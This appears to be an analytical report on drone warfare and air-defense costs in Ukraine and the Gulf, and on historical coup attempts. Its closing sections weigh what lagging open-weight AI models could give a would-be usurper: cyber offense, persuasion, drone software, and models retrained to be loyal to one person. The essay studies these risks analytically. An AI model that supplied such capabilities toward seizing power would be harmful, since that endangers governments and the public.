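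A Shahed flies to a fixed point, but a missile that stops it has to catch a moving object, which takes high speed, long range and precise guidance. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives this as the main reason why American defensive missiles cost about twice as much as offensive ones on average. The gap is far wider when a Patriot, an American missile that can also stop ballistic missiles, shoots down a Shahed. The newest Patriot missile costs about $4 million, and the Washington Times (2026) puts the price of an attack drone at $50,000, so one missile costs as much as about 80 drones.

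### What it costs to stop 100 drones

If the defenders fire two Patriots at each drone in case one misses, stopping 100 drones takes 200 missiles. The missiles cost $800 million and the drones cost $5 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is 160. The price of the drone is the least certain of these figures. If it were $25,000, the ratio would be 320.

Defenders can also run out of missiles. The United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot missiles before the Iran war, according to Small Wars Journal. At two missiles per drone, that stock could have stopped 1,165 drones, fewer than the 1,422 that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone detected in the first eight days of March.

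Interceptor drones are much cheaper. They are small, fast drones that ram the attacker or explode next to it. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that those used in Ukraine typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 and that Ukrainian officials claim success rates above 60%. At a 60% success rate, stopping one drone takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 interceptors on average, so stopping 100 takes about 167. At $4,000 each, these cost about $667,000, and the ratio falls to 0.13.

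This assumes the defenders can keep launching until they hit. If they have time for only two attempts at each drone, they stop 1 − 0.4² = 84% and use 140 interceptors, which cost $560,000. Firing two Patriots at each of the remaining 16 drones would cost $128 million, so more than 99% of the total cost comes from the drones the interceptors missed. Improving the interceptors to p = 0.8 would leave only four drones and cut the Patriot cost to $32 million.

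Even a very expensive shot can be worth firing. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that defenders should compare an interceptor's price with the loss it prevents, not with the price of the drone. Suppose a drone that nobody stops has a chance h of causing damage worth V, and a pair of missiles stops it with probability q. If the pair costs C, firing makes sense when

q × h × V > C.

With q = 0.95, h = 0.5 and C = $8 million, V must be at least about $17 million. A crew should therefore fire to protect a $2.5 billion destroyer but not an empty warehouse. Waiting for a cheaper shot can also be dangerous. In the Red Sea, the American destroyer Gravely stopped a cruise missile with gunfire that probably cost less than the missile, but only after it had come within a mile of the ship.

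But a missile that can't be replaced for years is worth more than its purchase price. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used later against a ballistic missile, and CSIS analysts quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026) see no good alternative to the Patriot for stopping ballistic missiles.

### Ukraine in 2026: interceptor drones, then jets

Ukraine defends itself with aircraft, missiles, interceptor drones, jamming and mobile fire groups, which are gun crews that drive to where they expect drones to pass. Jamming works because satellite navigation signals are so faint when they reach a drone that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them, making the drone drift off course. Russia has responded with jam-resistant navigation systems such as the Kometa-M, which investigators have also found in the wreckage of a Russian-made drone in the UAE.

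Russia also sends decoys, which make defenders waste ammunition and attention. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counts 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas shot down that month. Parodiyas are decoys, and Gerberas are cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys too. If this count is consistent with the military's separate count of Shaheds, only about 2,170 of the 4,455 were propeller-driven Shaheds, and the rest, about half, were Gerberas or Parodiyas.

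Interceptor drones did very well at first. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55% more interceptor missions in March than in February, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

In June Russia began using jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers, about 350 that month and 1,500 in July. They cruise at 450 to 500 km/h and can reach 650 km/h near the target, too fast for the interceptors Ukraine had, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*. *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

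Ukraine has since recovered much of the lost ground.

| Period in 2026 | Jet Shaheds launched | Share stopped | Number not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1–26 | 2,730 | 55% | 47 |
| October | about 4,000 | 66% | 43 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 36 |

The September figures come from President Zelensky. The October figures combine the ministry's count with the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and the November figures come from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The share of drones that Ukraine failed to stop fell by half, but Russia launched more each day, so the number that got through fell by only about a quarter. Some of those drones may have crashed or missed, so that number isn't a count of hits.

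Ukraine still stops slower drones far more reliably than jet-powered ones. It stopped 91% of them in the last week of the table (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*). In November, Ukraine downed 82% of the 6,421 drones of all types counted in Russia's night attacks (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*).

On December 6 Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the interception rate for jet-powered drones at about 80%. *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (2026) emphasizes the growing role of American-designed F-16 fighters and finds no evidence that new interceptor drones explain the improvement. Flying a fighter against every drone is expensive, and maintenance keeps some F-16s on the ground.

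Cheap interceptors for jet-powered drones are hard to make because they need jet engines too. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told NV that capable enough turbojet systems cost $45,000 to $100,000. At a 60% success rate, stopping one drone would cost $75,000 to $167,000. That is more than the $50,000 estimate for an attack drone, though a jet-powered Shahed presumably costs more than a propeller-driven one. Ukraine would still spend far less per drone than with Patriots, but it would lose the large cost advantage it had in the spring.

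Ukraine attacks Russia in the same way. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) calculates from Russian military reports that Russia shot down 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the beginning of the year and 537 a day by November. Russia doesn't publish how many it missed, so these figures can't show how well its defenses work.

### The Iran war: most drones stopped, heavy damage anyway

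The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran answered with attacks on Gulf states, many of which host American forces. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on March 1. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that by March 8 the UAE had intercepted 1,342 of the 1,422 drones it had detected, or 94%. The UAE then began publishing less data, so its later interception rate is unknown.

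Iran's daily drone attacks fell by about 83% after the fifth day, according to FPRI (2026), a research institute in Philadelphia. ISW's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) credits American and Israeli strikes with weakening Iran's ability to retaliate. CSIS sees signs that Iran planned to start with a shock and continue at a pace it could sustain. Both explanations may be partly right. Bombing launch sites and factories can stop drones without shooting down each one, but it didn't end the campaign. Fighting resumed after ceasefires in April and June, and Iran was still attacking bases in Kuwait and Bahrain in mid-November, according to Alashray's *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (2026).

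By June the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026)), but enough got through to do serious damage. Reuters' *Iran’s precision strikes picked apart Gulf infrastructure, blunting US war plans* (2026) identified at least 135 drone and missile attacks on 84 infrastructure sites. The attacks stopped operations at the UAE port of Fujairah for weeks, hit cooling equipment at Qatar's main gas plant and burned down a pumping station on an important Saudi pipeline.

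Intercepting 94% of drones is not enough to protect a plant that depends on one piece of equipment a few meters wide. If 20 drones head for that equipment and defenders have an independent 94% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. The Iranians also had to know which equipment mattered, and a language model might give some of that expertise to an attacker without engineers.

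AP's *Iran's strikes on US bases in Middle East* found that more than 115 strikes had also damaged 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August. Iran first targeted aircraft hangars and the systems that detect incoming attacks, which made later strikes easier. The deadliest known attack of the war on American troops was a drone strike at a Kuwaiti port that killed six soldiers on March 1.

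Air defenses used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. By late July the United States had an estimated 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors, about a third of its prewar stock. It also had an estimated 234 to 278 interceptors for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, down from 452. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that both stocks will take at least three years to recover. Iran's ballistic missiles accounted for much of the interceptor use, so drones alone don't explain the shortage.

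Whether the defense succeeded depends on its goal. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judged in July that Iran's attacks had been unable to diminish American and allied operations. That looks less certain since two regional officials told AP in October that the United States had moved many aircraft, air defenses and other equipment out of the Gulf. Iran did not win control of the air, but Reuters concludes that its strikes have given it great leverage in peace negotiations.

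### Onboard AI and the jammed radio link

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs very little AI. AI matters more for the small drones that pilots steer by live video toward vehicles and soldiers. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred meters because the drone drops low behind trees or hills and jammers tend to be near the target. The pilot then loses the video, and the drone usually misses.

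Onboard target recognition lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link. The pilot selects a target while the link still works. Software on the drone then finds the same object in each video frame and steers to keep it in the center of the picture. More advanced versions can also search for a type of target, such as a tank, without a pilot selecting one.

The models that do this are much smaller than the ones behind chatbots. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a widely used family of object detectors from 2023, has about 3 million parameters, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. Such a small model can run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars or less. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computer module for robots, in a Russian V2U attack drone.

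Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If a small drone costs $500, each hit takes an average of 6.7 drones and costs about $3,300 at a 15% hit rate. At 75%, it takes 1.3 drones and costs about $670, plus the price of the extra computer on each drone. Hit rates will vary with the weather, the camera and how well the target is hidden.

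The lag of open-weight language models hardly matters to an attacker. A drone's software has to keep a target vehicle in the center of the camera image, and freely available software has been able to do this for years. Better models could still help drones ignore decoys, cooperate with one another or find hidden targets, but an attacker can do a lot of damage without these abilities.

### What stronger AI can do for air defense

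Defenders have more use for better software than attackers do. They have to notice a small object among birds, aircraft and radar clutter, predict where it is going and decide who should shoot at it. Ukraine's Delta system combines radar, microphones, cameras and other sources into one picture. A model that recognizes a drone's engine noise more reliably gives crews earlier warning and fewer false alarms. Defenders also have trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In March, Kuwaiti air defenses mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile targets and shot them down.

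Coordination can also save interceptors. Suppose 10 drones approach and 10 crews have one interceptor each, with a 60% chance of a hit. If each crew picks a target at random, several may chase the same drone while other drones fly past. The chance that a particular drone survives is (1 − 0.06)^10, or 54%, and the crews stop 4.6 drones on average. If software gives each crew a different target, they stop 6 on average.

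But software can't make those 10 interceptors stop more than 6 drones on average unless it improves their aim. With 20 interceptors, two for each drone, the crews would stop 8.4. Assigning targets is an ordinary optimization problem that computers could solve long before chatbots existed, so a frontier model adds little to this part of the defense.

Most recent evidence suggests that equipment is the main limit. Ukrainian engineers can design an interceptor fast enough to catch a jet, but Rakhmanin says the country's factories can make turbojet engines only in small quantities, while Russia has at least two plants of its own and access to cheap Chinese engines. Ukraine also needs more F-16s and more spare parts for those it has. The United States knows how to build Patriots but still needs years to replace them.

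The best argument on the other side is speed, because a gun crew with six seconds to react may not have time to aim, while an automated turret might. According to Ukraine's defense ministry, turrets of this kind run by private air-defense groups had destroyed more than 60 targets by early November. That is few compared with the more than 8,000 aerial targets Ukraine's forces stopped in October, but the turrets are new. Their aiming software is probably closer to the small models attackers use than to a frontier model.

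Stronger AI might help more before the attack, by speeding up the design of interceptors or predicting what the enemy will do next. Harasym and colleagues argue that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the jet-powered drones, which gave Russia a lead of several months. With a better forecast, Ukraine could have started production earlier if its leaders had believed the forecast, but it would still have needed the engines.

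### Spider's Web: attacking from inside the country

The defenses described so far depend on detecting a drone while it is still far away. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, evaded such defenses by launching small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an operation called Spider's Web. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on the trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew a short distance to bombers parked in the open. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

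The SBU says it used 117 drones, hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage, but American officials told Reuters that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite images showed wrecked bombers at Belaya and at Olenya in the Arctic, but no clear losses at the other bases Ukraine said it attacked. Russia admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases and said it had repelled the other attacks.

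Even on the lower estimate, the exchange greatly favored Ukraine. Russia lost about 10 large aircraft of types it no longer produces, while the 117 drones cost $234,000 in total if each cost $2,000. Transport, agents and a year and a half of preparation must have cost far more than the drones.

People controlled the drones over Russia's mobile phone networks. The SBU said some drones switched to AI and followed a planned route when they lost the signal. It hasn't shown how many hits depended on the AI, so the operation is weak evidence about AI. It is better evidence that attackers inside a country can get around air defenses built to watch its borders.

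A usurper usually starts inside the country and wouldn't have to smuggle drones across a border. But Spider's Web took a professional intelligence service a long time, and discovery at any point could have ruined it. It worked partly because the bombers stood outdoors at known locations. Defenders can make a second attack harder without a frontier model, by using hangars, nets and guards who inspect nearby trucks. People have used drones to attack political leaders and to fight Myanmar's military government, with mixed results.

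### Whether drones favor offense

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones had not shifted the balance toward offense. They described air war as a contest between hiding and finding, in which attackers try to reach their targets unseen and defenders try to find them without exposing their own radars and missiles. They examined the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defenses and jamming, and needed support from other forces to be effective. On this view, Azerbaijan's drones did well against Armenia in 2020 largely because Armenia's air defenses were poor.

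Most of the drones that drew attention in those wars were reusable aircraft such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which cost millions of dollars, so losing many of them was a serious problem. A Shahed is meant to be used only once, and an attacker can keep launching them even when 80% or 90% are intercepted. The argument that drones are vulnerable is therefore weaker for today's cheap drones than for those that Calcara and colleagues studied.

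Their broader point has held up better. Ukraine's interceptors gave it the advantage in spring, Russia regained it with jets in summer, and Ukraine had recovered part of it by December. Neither side found a lasting solution. Iran also used missiles alongside its drones and struck warning systems early.

On the ground, drones seem to have made attacking harder. Both armies in Ukraine watch the area around the front line constantly, and a cheap drone can destroy a vehicle within minutes of an operator spotting it. Attackers have to leave cover and move, while defenders can stay hidden. Ukraine says it stopped more than 43,000 of Russia's short-range drones in October. In *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (2026), Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS calculate that Russia's most prominent offensives since 2024 have advanced only 15 to 70 meters a day on average. Mines, trenches and Russian tactics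 also slowed these offensives.

These findings are compatible, because destroying something and capturing it are different tasks. Cheap drones let a weaker side burn pumping stations or parked bombers for less than it costs to defend them, but they make it dangerous to drive a column of soldiers down a road. A usurper moving troops into the capital would face that danger if units loyal to the government had drones. If a usurper already held the capital, he could use drones to keep those units out.

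## Caracas, Libreville, Baghdad and Myanmar: from a successful attack to political power

The attacks described so far did real damage, but none of them put the attacker in power. A usurper can have four aims: to disrupt a government so that it can't do its work for a while, to coerce it into a decision while it stays in office, to take its place, and then to hold that place against everyone who objects.

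Cheap attacks are best suited to disruption, because one success in many attempts may be enough. Coercion is harder, because the government has to believe that the attacks will continue and that giving in would stop them. An attacker who wants to replace the government needs soldiers and officials to obey him, and to keep obeying him if he is to stay in power. Once in power, he also has to defend bases, roads and ministries, and his opponents can choose where to strike.

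In Caracas, Libreville and Baghdad, small groups with modest means attacked the national leadership, and all three governments survived. In Myanmar, the army took power and then had to defend it against cheap drones. Nobody is known to have used AI to run any of these attacks. The cases can show how governments and armies respond when an attack gets past their defences, but not how often attacks using AI would do so.

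### Caracas, August 2018

President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela was speaking to hundreds of soldiers on live television when a drone carrying about a kilogram of plastic explosive blew up 100 yards away. Fourteen seconds later, a second drone crashed into an apartment building two blocks away, according to AINonline's *Venezuelan Attack Stokes Fresh Drone Fears* (2018). Both drones were commercial models. The blasts injured seven soldiers, and Maduro was back on national television three hours later.

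Accounts differ on why the attack failed. BusinessLIVE's *Maduro's assassination attempt shows how lethal drones can be* (2018) credits radio jamming. *Venezuela President in Apparent Failed Drone Assassination Attempt* (Murison, 2018) reports that a group calling itself the National Movement of Soldiers in T-shirts claimed responsibility and said snipers had shot the drones down. Some people suspected that Maduro had staged the attack, but David Smilde of the Washington Office on Latin America did not think so and called it amateurish (WOLA, 2018).

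If jamming caused the attack to fail, onboard target recognition might have let the attackers kill Maduro with technology well behind the frontier.

But his death wouldn't have given them the presidency. They had no known force ready to occupy the palace or give orders to the army, so power would most likely have passed to someone else in his government. The attack disrupted a parade, and Venezuelan authorities soon detained six people. Eric Farnsworth of AS/COA, an organization that works on Latin America, said Maduro could use the incident to detain opponents and tighten his grip on the military (Forero and Vyas, in *Venezuela Says Drone Attack Targeted President Maduro*).

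### Libreville, January 2019

Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people thought he was dead. In December the vice president announced that Bongo had had a stroke. The government then released a video of his traditional New Year's address, which was supposed to end the speculation.

The video had the opposite effect. Critics noticed that Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average, and that his speech seemed different from before. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him twice, argued that the video was a deepfake.

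Forensic examiners didn't confirm this. Digital forensics specialist Hany Farid told reporters that something didn't look right but that he couldn't be sure. The detection company Deeptrace didn't believe the video was a deepfake, though it wasn't certain either (Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019)). Later that year, Deeptrace (2019) reported that subsequent forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation, but it didn't name the examiners. This doesn't prove that the video was genuine, but a stroke could explain Bongo's stiff face and changed speech, and he later appeared in public.

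On January 7, a week after the video's release, soldiers took over the state radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said they wanted to restore democracy, and the group called on people to "rise up," The Independent reported. Security forces retook the building the same day and freed hostages. They killed two plotters and arrested eight others. By the next day schools and markets had opened, the radio was back on air and the phones were working again (Associated Press' *Gabon Officials Inspect Radio Building of Attempted Coup* (2019)).

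The plotters controlled a microphone for a few hours but apparently lacked the troops to protect it. They had cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president, and something was wrong with him whether or not the video was real. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) concludes that the mere idea of deepfakes accelerated the crisis. That is plausible, but Gabonese people already had good reasons for suspicion, because the government had hidden the president's condition for months and his family had ruled since 1967. The soldiers might have acted even if no one had suspected a deepfake.

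Gabon's next coup, in August 2023, succeeded. Hours after election officials declared Bongo the winner of a third term, officers again announced a takeover, this time on state television (Northeastern University's *What prompted the coup in Gabon?*). Both groups had a broadcast, so the outcomes probably differed because of how much of the army supported each group.

### Baghdad, November 2021

At about 2:30 a.m. on November 7, drones carrying explosives hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, inside Baghdad's fortified Green Zone. They wounded six or seven guards but not Kadhimi. The Washington Institute's *Muqawama Meltdown, Part 2* says two small quadcopters struck the house, while USIP's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack* says the attackers launched three.

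Iran-backed militias had refused to accept the results of the previous month's election. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, blamed the attack on Iran-linked groups that saw they could not legally "cling to power." Two of the militias suggested that someone had faked it.

If the attackers wanted to coerce other politicians, their timing was poor. The two militias had been warning their allies not to join a new government without them. Some of those allies condemned the attack, and the Washington Institute judged that the militias might now be even more isolated. Kadhimi received strong international support. Still, intimidation is hard to measure, because politicians who give in to it have little reason to say so.

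Rumors of a coup started within minutes of the explosions. Kadhimi appeared on television right after the attack to call for calm (MEES (2021)), and his office released footage of him with his top security commanders the same day (BusinessLIVE's *Iraq leader condemns ‘cowardly’ drone attack on his home* (2021)). Viewers could see that he was alive and that the commanders were still with him.

The technology mattered more in Baghdad than in Libreville. The drones got into one of the best-guarded districts in Iraq, and the Washington Institute thought their design suggested a talented engineering team. But even a perfect strike would have killed only one man, and politicians were already arguing about his successor.

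### Myanmar: when the usurper has to defend

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on February 1, 2021. It killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed, and an armed uprising spread across much of the country. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, puts the army's strength at 350,000 troops. The army also had fighter jets and the state's oil and gas revenue, but it had to defend bases, towns and highways all over the country.

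The resistance had few heavy weapons. Its fighters bought commercial drones, many of them built for farm work, and fitted them with small bombs. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the conflict-tracking group ACLED, dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups since then.

In October 2023 three ethnic armies in Myanmar started an offensive, Operation 1027, in which they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* reports that they overran about 180 bases within weeks. By late 2024 the military had stable control of only 21% of the country, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites. The three armies also had artillery and had prepared for months, so drones weren't the only reason for their success.

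A Myanmar army officer told AFP, "We were very weak in technology and suffered much" (*Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters’ drone tactics*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The junta adapted, partly by putting jammers in almost all of its major bases. The jammers can block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 meters, while most resistance drones can use only three. One small resistance group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones.

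The junta also copied its opponents, buying 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a Directorate of Drone Warfare that July. At the junta's request, China restricted exports of drones and parts to the resistance. The restrictions and other problems roughly doubled the price of an agricultural drone, from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 in 2025.

In January 2024 resistance groups carried out more than 130 drone strike events and the military five or six, but by February 2025 the military was ahead, with nearly 50 (DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*). The resistance's lead in drones had lasted a little over three years.

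The army also began to win back towns. Insurgents had needed months to capture Kyaukme, on the main trade route to China, but the army retook it in three weeks in 2025. Drones were again only part of the reason. The army had drafted more than 60,000 men and stepped up its air strikes, and China had pressed several ethnic armies to stop fighting or stop supplying others.

Jammers have limits too. In the town of Falam, the army kept jammers on around its last base, so resistance fighters captured the base with small arms instead of drones. Drones can also avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin optical fiber that carries the pilot's commands. Narang (2025) says the resistance adopted such drones, while Arnold says it made no similar shift, even during 2025.

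As of 2026, the coup's leader calls himself president, but the resistance still holds more than a third of Myanmar, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026). One ethnic army has used electronic warfare to bring down the junta's drones, including large ones that carried food and ammunition to a besieged base (Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*).

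Resistance drones that cost a few hundred dollars also threaten the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons. The drones strike while the helicopters are hovering or unloading, when even a crude drone can reach the rotor. Midgard OSINT Review's *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (2026) predicts that successful attacks will lead to abandoned outposts rather than fewer air strikes, because the drones can't reach the junta's jets. Militarnyi's *Rebel FPV Drone Struck Russian-Made Mi-17 Belonging to Myanmar’s Military Junta* (2026) reported another hit on December 4.

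Cheap drones have helped deny the junta control of much of Myanmar for years, but they haven't removed it from the capital. The junta could absorb heavy losses because it had revenue, conscripts and foreign suppliers. A smaller group that seized a capital but lacked these would be much more vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Which capabilities could a lagging model supply?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists four kinds of AI capability that could help a small group stage a coup: weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense. The paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts in such fields, a much higher standard than most of the attacks in earlier sections required. The table compares its list with what lagging models can do now.

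| Capability | What a lagging model can supply | What the group would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Exploits for some published flaws; routes through some protected test networks | Reliable access to one chosen, well-defended system |
| Persuasion | Propaganda and conversations not much less persuasive than a frontier model's | An audience, and soldiers who will obey |
| Weapons development | Help with software for small drones | Factories, engines and explosives |
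| Strategic planning | Drafts and criticism of a plan | Evidence that the plan would work against real opponents |

The planning row is the least certain, because none of the tests described so far measured political or military strategy. Lagging models have tended to do worse on long hacking tasks than on short ones, which may mean they would also manage a long campaign badly. Future frontier models will probably narrow these gaps, and downloadable models will probably follow after the usual lag.

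*AI-enabled coups* also points out that even dictators today need military personnel and civil servants. Those people can refuse to cooperate, but a usurper with AI workers loyal only to him would need fewer of them. He might not need a frontier model to get that loyalty, since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to serve one person. To guard a bridge or arrest a minister, he would still need people or large numbers of robots or drones.

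Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. An open-weight model can't give anyone this advantage, because the government, rival generals and a future resistance can all download it too. It could still help someone trying to seize power in a contest that favors the attacker, but it would also be available to people attacking him after he took over, just as commercial drones were available to the junta's opponents in Myanmar.

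Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. The project leaders would have little need for a lagging model, but a president or general might find one useful because he already has some of the people and equipment that the model can't supply.

### Could a few hours be enough?

One could argue, however, that a usurper's attacks don't need to work for long. He might use inexpensive attacks to cut off the phones, the state broadcaster and the president's office on the night his soldiers move. If defenders took two days to restore everything, a new government might already be in place. A model that lags behind the best ones would be good enough if it could cause a short failure at the right time.

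The three failed attacks give this argument some support. Maduro and Kadhimi both used television to show they were alive and in charge. If they had been unable to appear for a day, more officers might have wondered whether to keep obeying them. Myanmar's army also needed only a day to remove the elected government, and later successes by the army's opponents didn't restore it.

How much a blackout helps depends on what the plotters need other officers to do. Suppose a garrison commander gains G if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses L if he joins one that fails, and neither gains nor loses if he waits. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he should join only when

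p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

An officer who would lose four times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one needs to be more than 80% sure it will succeed before he joins. A blackout may raise his estimate from 30% to 60% by hiding that the president is safe, but he would still wait. His waiting doesn't help a lieutenant with a few men in a radio studio, who needs others to join him, but it could be decisive for a general who already has a brigade in the capital and only needs loyal units to stay in their barracks.

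A false announcement without troops behind it is much weaker. In May 2025 an influencer urged soldiers in Ivory Coast to rise up, then posted a video claiming that a coup was underway, using footage from another continent. The rumor spread widely across Africa (BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup*), but there was no coup for soldiers to join. The case only partly tests what a false announcement can do alone, since nobody had stopped the government from responding.

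The need for exact timing also takes away one of a weaker model's main advantages, which is that in many attacks it can make up for failures by trying again. A usurper can retry during months of preparation, as long as nobody notices and contains the intrusion, but he gets only one attempt on the night of the takeover. If he needs to disable three systems at the same hour, and each attack independently works 60% of the time, all three work only 22% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, all three work 51% of the time. A modest difference in reliability therefore matters more in a coordinated attack than in a search for any vulnerable system.

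Plotters who cut the phones may also lose contact with their own units, which makes it harder to deal with anything unexpected. The internet went down in Libreville on the day of the attempted coup (Jamaica Observer (2019)), possibly because the government cut it, and the coup still failed.

The argument does show that recovery within days is too slow for the communications a government uses to control its army. The government has to be able to prove within an hour or two that its leaders are alive and to give orders that officers can verify. It can prepare with backup radios, a second broadcasting site and standing instructions for units that lose contact. These measures don't require a frontier model, but they do require officers who would follow the instructions, and neither side can get such officers by having a better model.
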